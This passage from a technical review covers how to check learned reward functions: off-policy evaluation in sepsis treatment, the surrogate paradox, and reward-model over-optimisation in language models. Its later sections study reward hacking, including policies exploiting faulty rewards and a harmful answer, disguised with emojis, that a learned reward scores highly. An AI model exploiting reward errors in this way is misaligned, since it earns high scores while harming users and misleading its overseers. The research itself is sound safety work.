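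The evaluator chooses weights within this range that give the lowest and the highest survival, keeping their average at 2. Estimated survival is then 48% to 65% under the high dose and 65% to 77% under the low dose, so the low dose still looks at least as good. If the probability could lie anywhere between 20% and 80%, the ranges become 36% to 74% for the high dose and 45% to 83% for the low dose. These ranges overlap so much that the evaluator can't tell from the records which dose is better.

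In the example, the wider limits are correct and contain the true rates of 70% and 60%. An evaluator who chose the narrower limits would have recommended the worse dose. The evaluator can't choose between the limits using the records, so they need clinicians' opinions or other studies. But the calculation turns a vague worry about confounding into a specific question that a clinician can try to answer.

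The ranges widen quickly over a long stay. With limits of 40% and 60% at every step, a record's true weight after 18 steps could be more than 50 times its estimated weight. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (Bennett and Kallus, 2021) describes methods that keep such intervals manageable by restricting the confounding. One allows confounding at only one step, and another assumes that the hidden factor's value at each step doesn't depend on its earlier values. Frailty fits neither assumption, because a frail patient stays frail throughout.

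Chandak and colleagues show that off-policy evaluation is possible under very general confounding if the probabilities of the recorded actions are known. This condition holds when a computer chose the actions and logged their probabilities, but seldom when clinicians chose them.

### Using two imperfect signs of a hidden cause

Bennett and Kallus's method, proximal reinforcement learning, uses recorded signs of the hidden factor. Suppose the records contain two signs of frailty, such as a blood result and a note about difficulty walking. Each appears in 80% of frail patients and 20% of robust ones. Among equally frail patients, the signs are unrelated to each other, to the dose and to survival.

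Adjusting for one sign in the ordinary way gives a survival rate of 61% for the high dose. This is closer to the true 70% than the original 58%, but still wrong because the sign is unreliable. With two signs, the evaluator can do better. Among high-dose patients with the first sign, 52.4% survived and 76.5% also had the second sign. Among those without the first sign, 70% survived and 50% had the second. The evaluator looks for a score x for patients with the second sign and a score y for those without it, such that the average score equals the survival rate in both groups:

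0.765x + 0.235y = 0.524

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.70

The solution is x = 0.37 and y = 1.03. Half of all patients have the second sign, so the average score over all patients is 0.70, which is the true survival rate under the high dose. The evaluator has found this rate without observing frailty. The individual scores aren't survival rates, and one of them is above 100%. Bennett and Kallus call such scores a bridge function. For a sequence of treatments, they find bridge functions by solving linked problems of this kind.

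Bennett and Kallus tested the method on simulated sepsis patients over three steps, with eight possible combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation. The simulated clinicians knew which patients had diabetes, but a random quarter of patients were recorded as not having diabetes, whether or not they had it. The target policy was trained on these faulty records. Its true value was −2.28, worse than the existing policy's −1.80. They drew 10,000 records, estimated the target policy's value, and repeated this 50 times.

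| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | How often it ranked the new policy below the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model that ignores confounding | −1.26 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Proximal, best single setting | −2.37 | 0.60 | 82% |
| Proximal, median of many settings | −2.46 | 0.18 | 100% |

The ordinary model ranked the worse policy higher every time. Its estimates varied little, and their average error was about 19 times their standard deviation, so an evaluator who judged them by their stability would have trusted them.

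The proximal method's estimates were much closer to the true value on average but less stable. They depended on technical settings, and an evaluator could identify the best single setting only by knowing the true value. Bennett and Kallus therefore tried 81 settings, discarded estimates outside the range of observed rewards, and took the median of the rest, which an evaluator could do in practice. They describe their experiments as a proof of concept and report high variance even in a toy problem.

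The test also had advantages that hospital records lack. It had 3 steps, while Tan and colleagues' sepsis records have up to 18. The simulated clinicians chose treatments at random 10% of the time, so they used each treatment at least occasionally. The researchers built the simulator, so they knew which variables could serve as signs of the hidden factor. In a hospital, someone would have to argue that two recorded variables meet the conditions, which can't be proved from the records alone. If clinicians never gave a treatment to some kind of patient, signs of the hidden factor don't show how those patients would have responded to it.

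### Choosing robot policies in 2026

Robotics researchers can use off-policy evaluation more freely because they can try a promising policy on a robot afterwards. Deng and colleagues did this with a robot arm that stacks blocks. Using records of 150 runs guided by people and 100 by an existing policy, they estimated the success rates of three other policies, which succeeded in 81%, 58.5% and 33% of real attempts. The average error was 7.5% of the true rate. That is accurate enough to separate the three policies, but a laboratory that required at least 80% success couldn't tell whether the best one qualified.

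*RACE* (2026) requires even less of the data. It ranks versions of a robot policy by their predictions on a fixed set of successful runs, without recorded rewards or new trials, to help shortlist versions for testing. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) addresses runs cut off by a time limit. The usual methods count these runs as failures, even if the robot was about to succeed. The paper's method gives such a run credit if it passed through states from which other runs went on to succeed. The method still evaluates only the policy that produced the runs.

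Deng and colleagues say their study doesn't establish whether the method can reliably rank policies on tasks absent from the data. They also warn that its accuracy depends on how well the data cover the situations and actions the target policy leads to. If nobody reached across the table in any of the 250 recorded runs, the block-stacking data can help a laboratory choose the best stacker, but they contain no evidence about whether the robot's arm would stop for a person's hand.

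## What to score against when the true reward is unknown

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value under whatever reward the evaluator supplies. If the evaluator supplies the learned reward, the estimate can be correct and still favour the worse treatment.

Suppose a hospital assigns treatments A and B at random to 50 patients each. A learned reward gives 1 point if the patient's blood pressure stabilizes and 0 otherwise. The table shows how many patients survived.

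| Treatment | Stable blood pressure | Unstable blood pressure | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 40 of 50 |
| B | 29 of 45 | 1 of 5 | 30 of 50 |
| Both | 53 of 70 | 17 of 30 | 70 of 100 |

The average reward is 0.5 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.7 for current practice. To evaluate the policy "always B", the evaluator gives each B record a weight of 2 and each A record a weight of 0, so the estimate is 2 × 45/100, or 0.9. This estimate is sound, because the hospital chose treatments at random, which rules out hidden confounding, and half the records match the policy. But if the hospital switches to B because 0.9 is higher than 0.7, survival will fall from 70% to 60%.

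More records would only make the 0.9 more precise. Checking whether the reward predicts survival doesn't help either, because patients with stable blood pressure did survive more often under both treatments. Overall, 76% of them survived, compared with 57% of the other patients. A change can raise a score that normally goes with good outcomes and still make the outcomes worse. This is called the surrogate paradox, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) discusses it in tests of language models.

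The paradox matters for methods that select rewards by correlation. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write candidate rewards for intensive-care treatment. One of their three tests measures how well a reward's total over each stay correlates with a score based on survival and organ failure. The blood-pressure reward has a correlation of 0.19 with survival, so a test of this kind would count in its favour.

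### What each way of checking needs

Kaufmann and colleagues list the need for a true reward as a drawback of off-policy evaluation. All four ways of checking a learned reward function need a standard to judge it against, but that standard doesn't always have to be a formula.

A reward distance needs the most from the reference, which has to give a number to every transition in the comparison. Off-policy evaluation needs a score only for the recorded outcomes, but evaluators can't score a harm that is missing from the records. Evaluators who run the policy don't have to decide in advance which outcomes count. For example, a nurse may notice that patients are swollen with fluid even if nobody planned to measure swelling. In a check by human judgement, the person's opinion is the reference.

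### Scoring with survival

An obvious way to avoid this circularity is to score the records with an outcome that doesn't have to be learned, such as survival. The same weights then give 0.6 for "always B" and 0.8 for "always A", so the evaluator ranks the right treatment higher.

Two evaluators could both score the same records by survival and still rank policies differently if they count deaths over different periods. The AI Clinician's reward counted deaths within 90 days. For their comparison rewards, Xu, Habib and colleagues count deaths only up to discharge from intensive care, because they think a policy should be judged only on what it can control. A policy penalised for a death 60 days after discharge might learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake. But under their rule, a patient who is discharged too early and dies a week later counts as a success.

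In some fields, deaths are also too rare to be a useful measure. At the US fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, a million miles of recorded driving would contain about 0.01 deaths, so almost any two driving policies would get the same score.

Even where deaths are common, counting only deaths misses other harms. In the study by Tan and colleagues, policies based on the learned reward were associated with more days free of organ support and faster recovery from shock, while mortality was about the same as with outcome-based rewards. Conversely, a policy can keep patients alive through very aggressive treatment, which Xu, Habib and colleagues call a "Pyrrhic Victory".

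Evaluators can add other outcomes to the score, but they then have to decide how much each is worth, which is the problem that led people to learn rewards. A sepsis reward in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) gives +15 for survival, −15 for death and −10 for violating treatment guidelines. It deducts 0.125 when the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure that runs from 0 to 24, rises by one point, and about 1.5 when lactate rises by one unit. A one-unit rise in lactate is therefore penalized about as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA. It is hard to imagine a clinician choosing that ratio if asked directly. These weights are for training, but an evaluator who reused them to score policies would be using a reward as doubtful as the one under test.

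Another problem with using the SOFA score as an outcome, which *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, is that its cardiovascular part depends on the vasopressor dose. In the original version, a patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1 point, and a patient on a high dose gets 4. A policy can therefore improve the score by withholding the drug, even if the patient gets no better.

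A reference can also contain plain mistakes. The formula printed for Xu, Habib and colleagues' survival test gives credit for each time step when the SOFA score is close to its admission value, so a patient whose organs recover quickly loses as much credit as one whose organs fail. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since the text describes a penalty for increases in the score.

### Outcomes for only some of the patients

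Sometimes the outcome people care about is recorded, but it arrives late or is missing for many patients. *A General Framework for Off-Policy Learning with Partially-Observed Reward* (Takehi, Asami and colleagues, 2025) explains that using only the patients with known outcomes gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. Using an early indicator for all patients reduces the noise, but the estimate is biased unless the indicator accurately stands in for the outcome, "which is untestable".

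Their method combines predictions based on short-term results with the few long-term outcomes that are known. Suppose 1,000 patients received a treatment and 90% of them reached stable blood pressure, but the hospital knows one-year survival for only 100 of them. A model predicts that 80% of stable patients and 40% of unstable ones survive, so its prediction for the whole group is 76%. Among the 100 patients with known outcomes, survival was 16 percentage points lower than predicted, so the corrected estimate is 60%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions make it vary less than an estimate from the 100 patients alone.

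Takehi and colleagues developed the method to train policies that make single decisions, but the same correction works for evaluation. The correction assumes that the chance of recording an outcome depends only on the patient's state before treatment. If patients who deteriorate afterwards are harder to trace, the 100 will look healthier than the rest.

Landesberg and Narayan apply a similar correction to language models and add a test of whether it still works for a new policy. A cheap automatic judge scored answers to 4,961 prompts from five systems, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted scores. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the cheap scores alone contained the true average in none of 50 repetitions. After they adjusted the cheap scores using trusted ones, about 95% of the intervals contained the true average. With trusted scores for 5% of the answers, they ranked 99% of pairs of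 systems correctly.

One of the five systems was deliberately unhelpful. The adjustment, which came from another system's answers, overrated the unhelpful system by 0.31 on average. Landesberg and Narayan found this by comparing the adjusted scores with a small sample of trusted scores for that system's own answers. When a system fails this test, they either redo the adjustment using its own answers or report no value for it.

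A hospital could use this test in the blood-pressure example, because it knows how many of the 50 patients on treatment B survived. Testing a policy that nobody has followed would require treating patients under that policy, which would amount to a clinical trial. Language models are an easier case because generating an answer costs little and is harmless. The 99% figure measures agreement with GPT-5, which may share some of the cheap judge's faults.

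### Reward, training or estimator

Suppose the evaluator has a good outcome score and estimates that 60% of patients would survive under a new policy trained on the learned reward, compared with 70% under current practice. The learned reward may favour the wrong treatment, or the reward may be fine but the training may have failed. It is also possible that the policy is good and the estimate is wrong, as in the frailty example, where the better dose looked 14 points worse.

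As with trial runs, comparing the new policy with clinicians' treatment under the learned reward can help separate a training error from a reward error. But the evaluator has to estimate this comparison from the same records and weights used to estimate survival, so confounding or poor coverage can distort both estimates. The evaluator could test the estimator separately by applying it to a treatment whose effect a randomised trial has already measured.

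Kaufmann and colleagues are therefore right that off-policy evaluation makes it hard to tell where an error came from, although extra comparisons can separate some of the sources. The problem is worse when the evaluator also has to learn the reward used for scoring. *Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2024) analyses a procedure that first learns a reward from people's preferences and then estimates a policy's value under it. An error in either step can make the final estimate wrong.

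### Estimating how people would rate the policy

Another option is to score the records with people's own ratings. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) studies how to evaluate a new language model using the feedback people gave on another model's responses. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem for sequences of decisions and tests its method on students and Parkinson's patients.

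In this set-up, a person gives one rating at the end of a run. Importance sampling handles such late ratings badly, so the method divides the rating among the steps. It looks for step scores whose discounted sum equals the rating and that are similar for similar states and actions. Evaluators can then use these scores in any standard estimator.

The medical experiment involved four people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in their brains. A policy adjusted the stimulation strength every two seconds, in sessions of more than ten minutes. The reward used for training penalised strong stimulation and a brain signal associated with the disease. The human score gave half its weight to the patient's satisfaction, a quarter to hand speed and a quarter to tremor.

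These two scores barely agreed. Each of the four patients tried six policies, and the rank correlations between the training reward and the human score were −0.6, −0.2, 0.09 and 0.09. Six policies are too few for a precise correlation, but there is no sign that the training reward could identify a patient's best policy. The ordinary correlations were negative for all four patients. The paper attributes this to the reward consisting only of penalties, but that alone can't make a correlation negative. Unless the researchers recorded penalties as positive numbers, policies that earned more reward tended to get worse human scores.

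With all four estimators the researchers tried, the new method had smaller errors and ranked the policies better than two simpler ways of using the human score. To measure these errors, the researchers had to run every policy on the patients for more than 100 minutes. Clinicians screened the policies first, and neurologists set a safe range for the stimulation. This is another case of staged testing in medicine, and doctors can adjust this treatment within seconds.

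The other experiment used records from 1,288 students in a statistics course. For each of 12 problems, a tutoring program chose whether a student should work alone, get hints or see the solution. The training reward was a point for each answer that was at least 80% correct, and the human score was the student's improvement between two exams. The correlation between the two was below 0.2 in every year. Gao, Gao and colleagues used four years of records to evaluate the four policies that ran in the fifth year. The table compares their method with the better of the two simpler methods on each measure. Regret is the loss from choosing the policy with the highest estimate instead of the best one.

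| Estimator | Rank correlation, simpler method | Rank correlation, new method | Regret, simpler method | Regret, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Doubly robust | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Marginalised weighting | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The new method ranked the policies better with every estimator but reduced regret with only one, so a college that wanted to pick a single policy would have gained little from it. The comparison is also noisy, since only 140 students took the course in the fifth year, about 35 per policy.

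This approach avoids the circularity because the ratings don't come from the reward under test. But *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* deals mainly with participants' own ratings. Many patients with septic shock can't rate their treatment, and some die. Clinicians could rate it for them, but according to the paper, this would need substantial changes to handle raters who disagree. The researchers also chose the weights for satisfaction, hand speed and tremor, so the human score was partly a hand-written reward.

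### Keeping only rewards that the records can evaluate

Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, start from the records and ask which rewards it would be possible to check with them. They argue that if a proposed reward leads to treatment very unlike the clinicians', the designer has probably forgotten something. They write the reward as a weighted sum of a few terms, train a policy on it and apply two tests. The policy's estimated value must be fairly close to that of the clinicians' practice under the same reward. The estimate must also be reasonably certain, which they define as

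lower confidence bound ≥ (1 − Δ) × estimated value

where Δ is a threshold the evaluator chooses. If the reward fails, an algorithm searches for the nearest set of weights that passes.

They applied this to taking patients off ventilators, using 6,883 admissions. All the patients had left hospital successfully, so survival couldn't be used to rank the policies. The reward penalized spending more than 48 hours on the ventilator, having to put the breathing tube back, and abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. The table shows the effective sample size before and after the search for policies tested on stretches of about 20 hours from a set of 3,883 admissions.

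| Initial reward | Effective sample size | Adjusted weights for the three penalties | New effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ventilation only | 2.0 | 0.82, 0.13, 0.05 | 13.3 |
| Replacing the tube only | 24.6 | −0.07, 0.82, 0.08 | 32.7 |
| Abnormal vital signs only | 113.1 | 0.25, −0.06, 0.68 | 119.1 |
| All three equally | 79.9 | 0.16, 0.43, 0.40 | 95.6 |

The search made every policy easier to evaluate, but the estimates are still imprecise. With an effective sample size of 13, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Two of the adjusted rewards also have a negative weight that turns a penalty into a small bonus, one for long ventilation and the other for having to replace the tube. The random search may have produced these weights by chance, but neither test rules them out.

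The blood-pressure reward would pass both tests at the threshold of 0.9 that Prasad and colleagues used for each in the ventilator study. Its policy has a value of 0.9, which is close enough to the 0.7 for current practice to pass one test. The 95% lower bound is roughly 0.5, and the other test requires only 0.09. The reward is therefore admissible, even though following it would cause ten deaths in every 100 patients. The tests limit how uncertain an estimate can be, but they don't check whether the score measures the right thing.

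The method can also preserve clinicians' bad habits. Prasad and colleagues say that clinicians tend to keep patients on ventilators longer than necessary, and the rewards that passed mostly favoured the same caution. In a simulated HIV task, the search moved two of a flawed reward's three weights close to the true ones. But the records in that task came from a policy trained on the true reward, so staying near them meant staying near good treatment.

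Failing the tests is weak evidence that a reward is bad. In *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a blog post about one person's small experiment with a word game, the effective sample size was practically zero for every tested policy that exploited a faulty reward. But it was also only 3% for a policy that had really improved. A low effective sample size means that a policy is unusual, and better treatment can be unusual too.

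### Building one expensive reference

If the true reward is available but expensive to consult, evaluators can consult it a limited number of times and fit a proxy. Gleave and colleagues suggest this for benchmarks, where many people need to check their rewards against the same standard. The EPIC distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

distance from candidate to truth ≤ distance from candidate to proxy + distance from proxy to truth

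If the proxy is within 0.05 of the truth and a candidate is 0.10 from the proxy, the candidate is between 0.05 and 0.15 from the truth. A second candidate 0.18 from the proxy is between 0.13 and 0.23 from the truth. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't be sure which candidate is better. In general, to be sure, the candidates' distances from the proxy have to differ by more than twice the proxy's maximum error.

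This saves money, but it doesn't provide the missing reference. The evaluator has to know that the proxy is within 0.05 of the true reward, and can only learn this by comparing the two. A panel of intensive-care doctors could provide a reference by scoring a few thousand transitions, but the 0.05 would then limit the proxy's distance from the panel's opinion.

The figure also applies only to the kind of transitions the panel scored. A proxy could match the panel on those and still have a false peak elsewhere, as the Mirage reward did. That fault would carry over into every comparison against the proxy, and a candidate with the same fault could rank above a correct one.

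Gleave and colleagues also mention training the proxy on a large set of human data and using it to judge methods trained on smaller or different sets. This can show how much accuracy a method loses with less data, but it is less useful for finding mistakes that the people supplying the data all make.

### Agreement between learned rewards

When no reference exists, Gleave and colleagues suggest measuring the distances between rewards learned by different methods or from different data, and grouping those that are close. They consider the rewards in larger groups more likely to be correct, because several methods reached a similar result.

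The argument holds if the methods make independent mistakes. Suppose each of three rewards has a 20% chance of having one of ten equally likely serious faults. The chance that all three are sound is about 51%, and the chance that all three have the same fault is less than 1 in 10,000, so if the three agree, they are almost certainly sound.

But learned rewards often come from the same records. If there is a 5% chance that those records mislead every method in the same way, agreement between the methods can't reduce the chance of a shared fault below 5%, however many the evaluator tries. The evaluator would learn more from using another hospital's data, or from comparing a reward learned from doctors' choices with one learned from patients' later health, than from adding another algorithm.

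Disagreement between rewards provides firmer evidence, and it doesn't require a reference. If two rewards are 0.4 apart, the triangle inequality implies that at least one of them is 0.2 or more from the true reward, whatever the true reward is. The evaluator still doesn't know which one to discard.

Gleave and colleagues also suggest examining one reward in a group closely and using their regret bound to extend the findings to nearby rewards. But the bound is useful only when the distances between rewards are very small, so evaluators would probably have to examine each reward separately.

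## Does a small reward error mean a safe policy?

Even if evaluators know the true reward, a learned reward can match it almost perfectly on their data and still produce a dangerous policy. Checks that don't require running a policy measure the learned reward's error on a dataset. But training pushes the policy toward whatever actions earn the most learned reward, including actions that are rare in that dataset.

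In an invented example, a controller repeatedly chooses between treatments A and B, whose true rewards are 1 and −5. Clinicians avoid B, so it appears in only 1 record in 1,000. A learned reward function correctly scores A at 1 but scores B at 5. Its error is 10 on the B records and zero on the rest, so its average error over the records is 0.01. The best policy under this learned reward always chooses B, which loses 6 points at every step compared with always choosing A.

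More testing on the same kind of records may not reveal the problem. An evaluator who draws 1,000 new records has a 37% chance of getting none with treatment B, and would then measure an error of zero.

### Low error, high regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* and work out when it can happen. They measure regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, so always choosing B has a regret of 1. They call data safe if every reward function with an average error below some limit leads to a policy with acceptably low regret.

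Their positive result is that a low enough average error guarantees low regret when the data contain every action in every state at least occasionally. In the example, a learned reward that is right about A has to overrate B by at least 6 points before B looks as good as A. B makes up a thousandth of the records, so this mistake adds at least 0.006 to the average error. Any learned reward with an average error below 0.006 therefore leads to the right policy. If B appeared in one record in a million, the error would have to be below 0.000006 to guarantee this.

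The general limit also depends on the rarest combination of state and action in the data. In an online summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri says reaching this limit would be infeasible in most realistic settings, because large problems always contain some very rare combinations.

Evaluators usually have to accept whatever error they can reach and hope that the data are good enough. Fluri and colleagues prove that for any fixed error, some realistic data allow high regret. Data allow this if they rarely contain the actions of some bad policy. If the permitted error is 0.01, B is rare enough if it makes up less than 1 in 600 records.

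Collecting a different mix of data doesn't always help. Suppose there are more than 600 treatments as bad as B. However the evaluator divides the records among them, at least one will appear in fewer than 1 in 600 records, and a reward with an average error below 0.01 can rank that treatment first. Fluri and colleagues prove that no mix of data is safe when there are enough bad policies with no state and action in common. This requires many possible actions, which a language model has. The sepsis controller has only 25 doses, so at most 25 policies could all choose different doses for the same patient, and the result applies there only if the permitted error is fairly large.

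Fluri and colleagues also found a list of inequalities that tests exactly whether data are safe. But writing down the inequalities requires knowing the true reward and the probabilities of what follows each action, so the test is practical only for toy problems.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models rarely optimise a learned reward without restraint. They usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is typically the model before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the actions a that the new policy π takes. It is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that the reference policy π_ref rarely takes. The best policy under the penalty takes each action with a probability proportional to

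π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/λ)

With clinicians' practice as the reference policy, the learned reward from the example gives these results:

| Penalty weight λ | How often the policy chooses B | True reward lost per step |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% | 6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 4.5 |
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.04 |

The penalty helps a lot, although even the most cautious of these policies loses more than the clinicians, who lose 0.006 per step. But the same penalty fails if B is rarer. If B appears in 1 record in 10,000, the learned reward for B can be 100 points too high with the same average error of 0.01. With λ at 1, always choosing B has a penalty of ln 10,000, or 9.2, but gains 94 points of learned reward, so the policy chooses B almost every time. Each tenfold drop in B's frequency adds only 2.3 to the penalty but allows an error ten times as large for the same average error.

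Fluri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed penalty weight, a learned reward with a small error can still lead to a policy with high regret if the data contain too little of what some worst policy does. They prove a similar result for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training language models on people's preferences. This result requires that the reference model give every answer some probability and that every prompt have at least one answer that is both bad enough and unlikely enough. Under these conditions, the learned reward can predict people's choices almost perfectly while the trained model has high regret.

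Fluri argues in a summary that real language models probably meet these conditions, because they concentrate nearly all their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever occur in the training data, so the learned reward function could score it highly without noticeably increasing the error.

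All these results concern the worst case. The data counts as unsafe if even one bad reward function fits it, even if no learning method would ever produce that function. In the example, a neural network trained on data that included other dangerous treatments might correctly predict that B is dangerous too. Fluri and colleagues leave open how often real training leads to a mismatch, and the summary calls their results weak evidence that current methods are not ready for high-stakes use. But such rewards do sometimes arise by accident, as when McKinney and colleagues' networks gave very high scores to squares in the outer room.

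### Over-optimisation of language models

Most of the evidence on how training exploits reward errors comes from language models, because researchers can let a model write bad answers without hurting anyone. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90% of the labels.

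They then optimised against the smaller models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With both methods, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward followed the formula

true reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward is highest at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the answers are no better than before optimisation. The researchers found this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it held up to 60,000.

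Normally distributed random errors alone would not explain the fall. If the learned reward were the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise were normally distributed with the same variance, a gain of 2 points in learned reward would bring an average gain of 1 point in true reward, so true reward would not fall on average. Gao and colleagues conclude that there must be some other kind of error, or noise with a different distribution.

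Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons brought higher true rewards and less over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes the same over-optimisation in methods that train directly on preferences, so leaving out the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

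### Do benchmark scores predict the trained policy?

Developers would like to choose the reward model with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether this works. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and evaluated the other nine against it, which gave 90 pairs. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies.

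The test pairs also mattered. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the reward model had to tell very good answers from middling ones. This fits the example of A and B, because a strongly optimised policy gives mostly high-scoring answers, and mistakes among those do the most damage. Random label errors are also a fairly mild fault. They make a reward less reliable overall, whereas a false peak like the one in the Mirage reward can leave accuracy almost unchanged.

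Malik and colleagues tested many more reward models for RewardBench 2. For 113 of them, the correlation between benchmark score and results with best-of-16 sampling was 0.87. The benchmark was much less useful with PPO. They used PPO to train the same language model with each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tasks. Its average before this training was 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Average after PPO |
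|---|---|---|
| Nine that matched the language model and its training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three that matched but scored poorly | 42.0, 21.9, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 66.7, 65.6 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Three built from a different version of the language model | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark scores separated the bad reward models from the good ones but didn't rank the good ones correctly. The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, improved the language model by only 0.4 points. Without the three poor scorers, the correlation between benchmark score and final result for the other 14 is about −0.7. That number depends on how many mismatched reward models the researchers included, but a developer who picked the top scorer would have chosen the worst of those 14.

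For each policy, Malik and colleagues report the version saved during training that scored best on the nine tasks, so the table can't show any decline with further training. Someone without a trusted score wouldn't know which version to keep.

Best-of-n results are probably easier to predict because this method can't move far from the original policy. The chosen answer is always one of n that the original model wrote, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before, while PPO has no such limit. In the example, choosing the best of 16 actions with the faulty reward would lead to B only 1.6% of the time.

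A reward model can also be accurate and still train a policy badly because its scores are too close together. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that training is slow if the reward varies little among the answers the policy is likely to give. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as

1 / (reward variance)^(1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10. Ranking every answer correctly doesn't help if the differences in score are tiny.

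Razin and colleagues altered a true reward by shrinking the differences between answers while keeping their ranking. This perfectly accurate reward improved the policy more slowly than learned rewards that ranked only about 60% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the training prompts, a reward's variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, compared with −0.28 for its accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the altered reward, and the comparison covered only a few rewards. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

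Slow training is inconvenient, but it doesn't carry the danger of over-optimisation, because the policy stays close to where it started. Razin and colleagues also found that training on an inaccurate reward could raise the true reward early on, then stop raising it or even lower it. A hospital that picks the reward that looks best after brief training could therefore pick the wrong one.

Work from 2026 has not settled which benchmark to trust. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models capture individual users' preferences. Its scores had a rank correlation with later results of 0.26 for best-of-n sampling and 0.37 for PPO, higher than the correlations for the two benchmarks it was compared with. But the reported values are all consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, and with so few models, even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

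*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdicts predicted the trained policy's performance only weakly. A score that also took the reasons into account correlated at 0.95 with performance on one benchmark. This suggests that some reward models reach the right verdict for reasons that stop working during training. Evaluators cannot use such a score on a sepsis reward that outputs only a number, because there are no written reasons to assess.

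### Testing where the policy will go

The simplest remedy is to test the reward on a wider range of cases. If half the test cases in the example used treatment B, the average error would be 5 instead of 0.01, which would be easy to notice. Evaluators can do this without running a policy, as long as someone can provide the right scores.

However, they can't cover every combination of state and dose. Even if each of the sepsis controller's 48 variables had only two levels, there would be about 7 quadrillion combinations, and evaluators may not guess which ones have the wrong reward.

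Alternatively, evaluators can train a policy, collect new labels for its behaviour, and update the reward. One round is enough to correct the error in the example, because the policy chooses B every time and a single correct label reveals the mistake. The next policy may expose a different error, so evaluators usually need several rounds. Even if the reward works for one policy, it may fail for a new one, as it did with McKinney and colleagues' running robot.

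In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training a reward model on labelled comparisons of the policy's own answers made it more accurate on those answers but less accurate on others. A reward model trained only on comparisons of other models' answers correctly ranked 58.7% of pairs of the policy's answers and 76.2% of pairs of other answers. Training only on comparisons of the policy's answers changed these figures to 66.0% and 63.0%. When 75% of the comparisons came from the policy, accuracy was almost as high on the policy's answers, at 65.6%, and was 73.2% on the others. Wen and colleagues, however, found that testing reward models on answers from the language model being trained did not consistently improve predictions of the final policy.

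Language model developers can do all of this before release, but a hospital can do only part of it. It can ask clinicians to label the strangest first doses that a new policy recommends for recorded patients. Labelling a whole course of treatment requires a simulator or a trial. If clinicians can learn that a dose is harmful only by giving it, the dose will harm the first patient before anyone can label it.

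The labels can also repeat the original mistake. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that developers usually judge a trained policy by human approval, which they also used to train the reward.

### Ensembles of rewards

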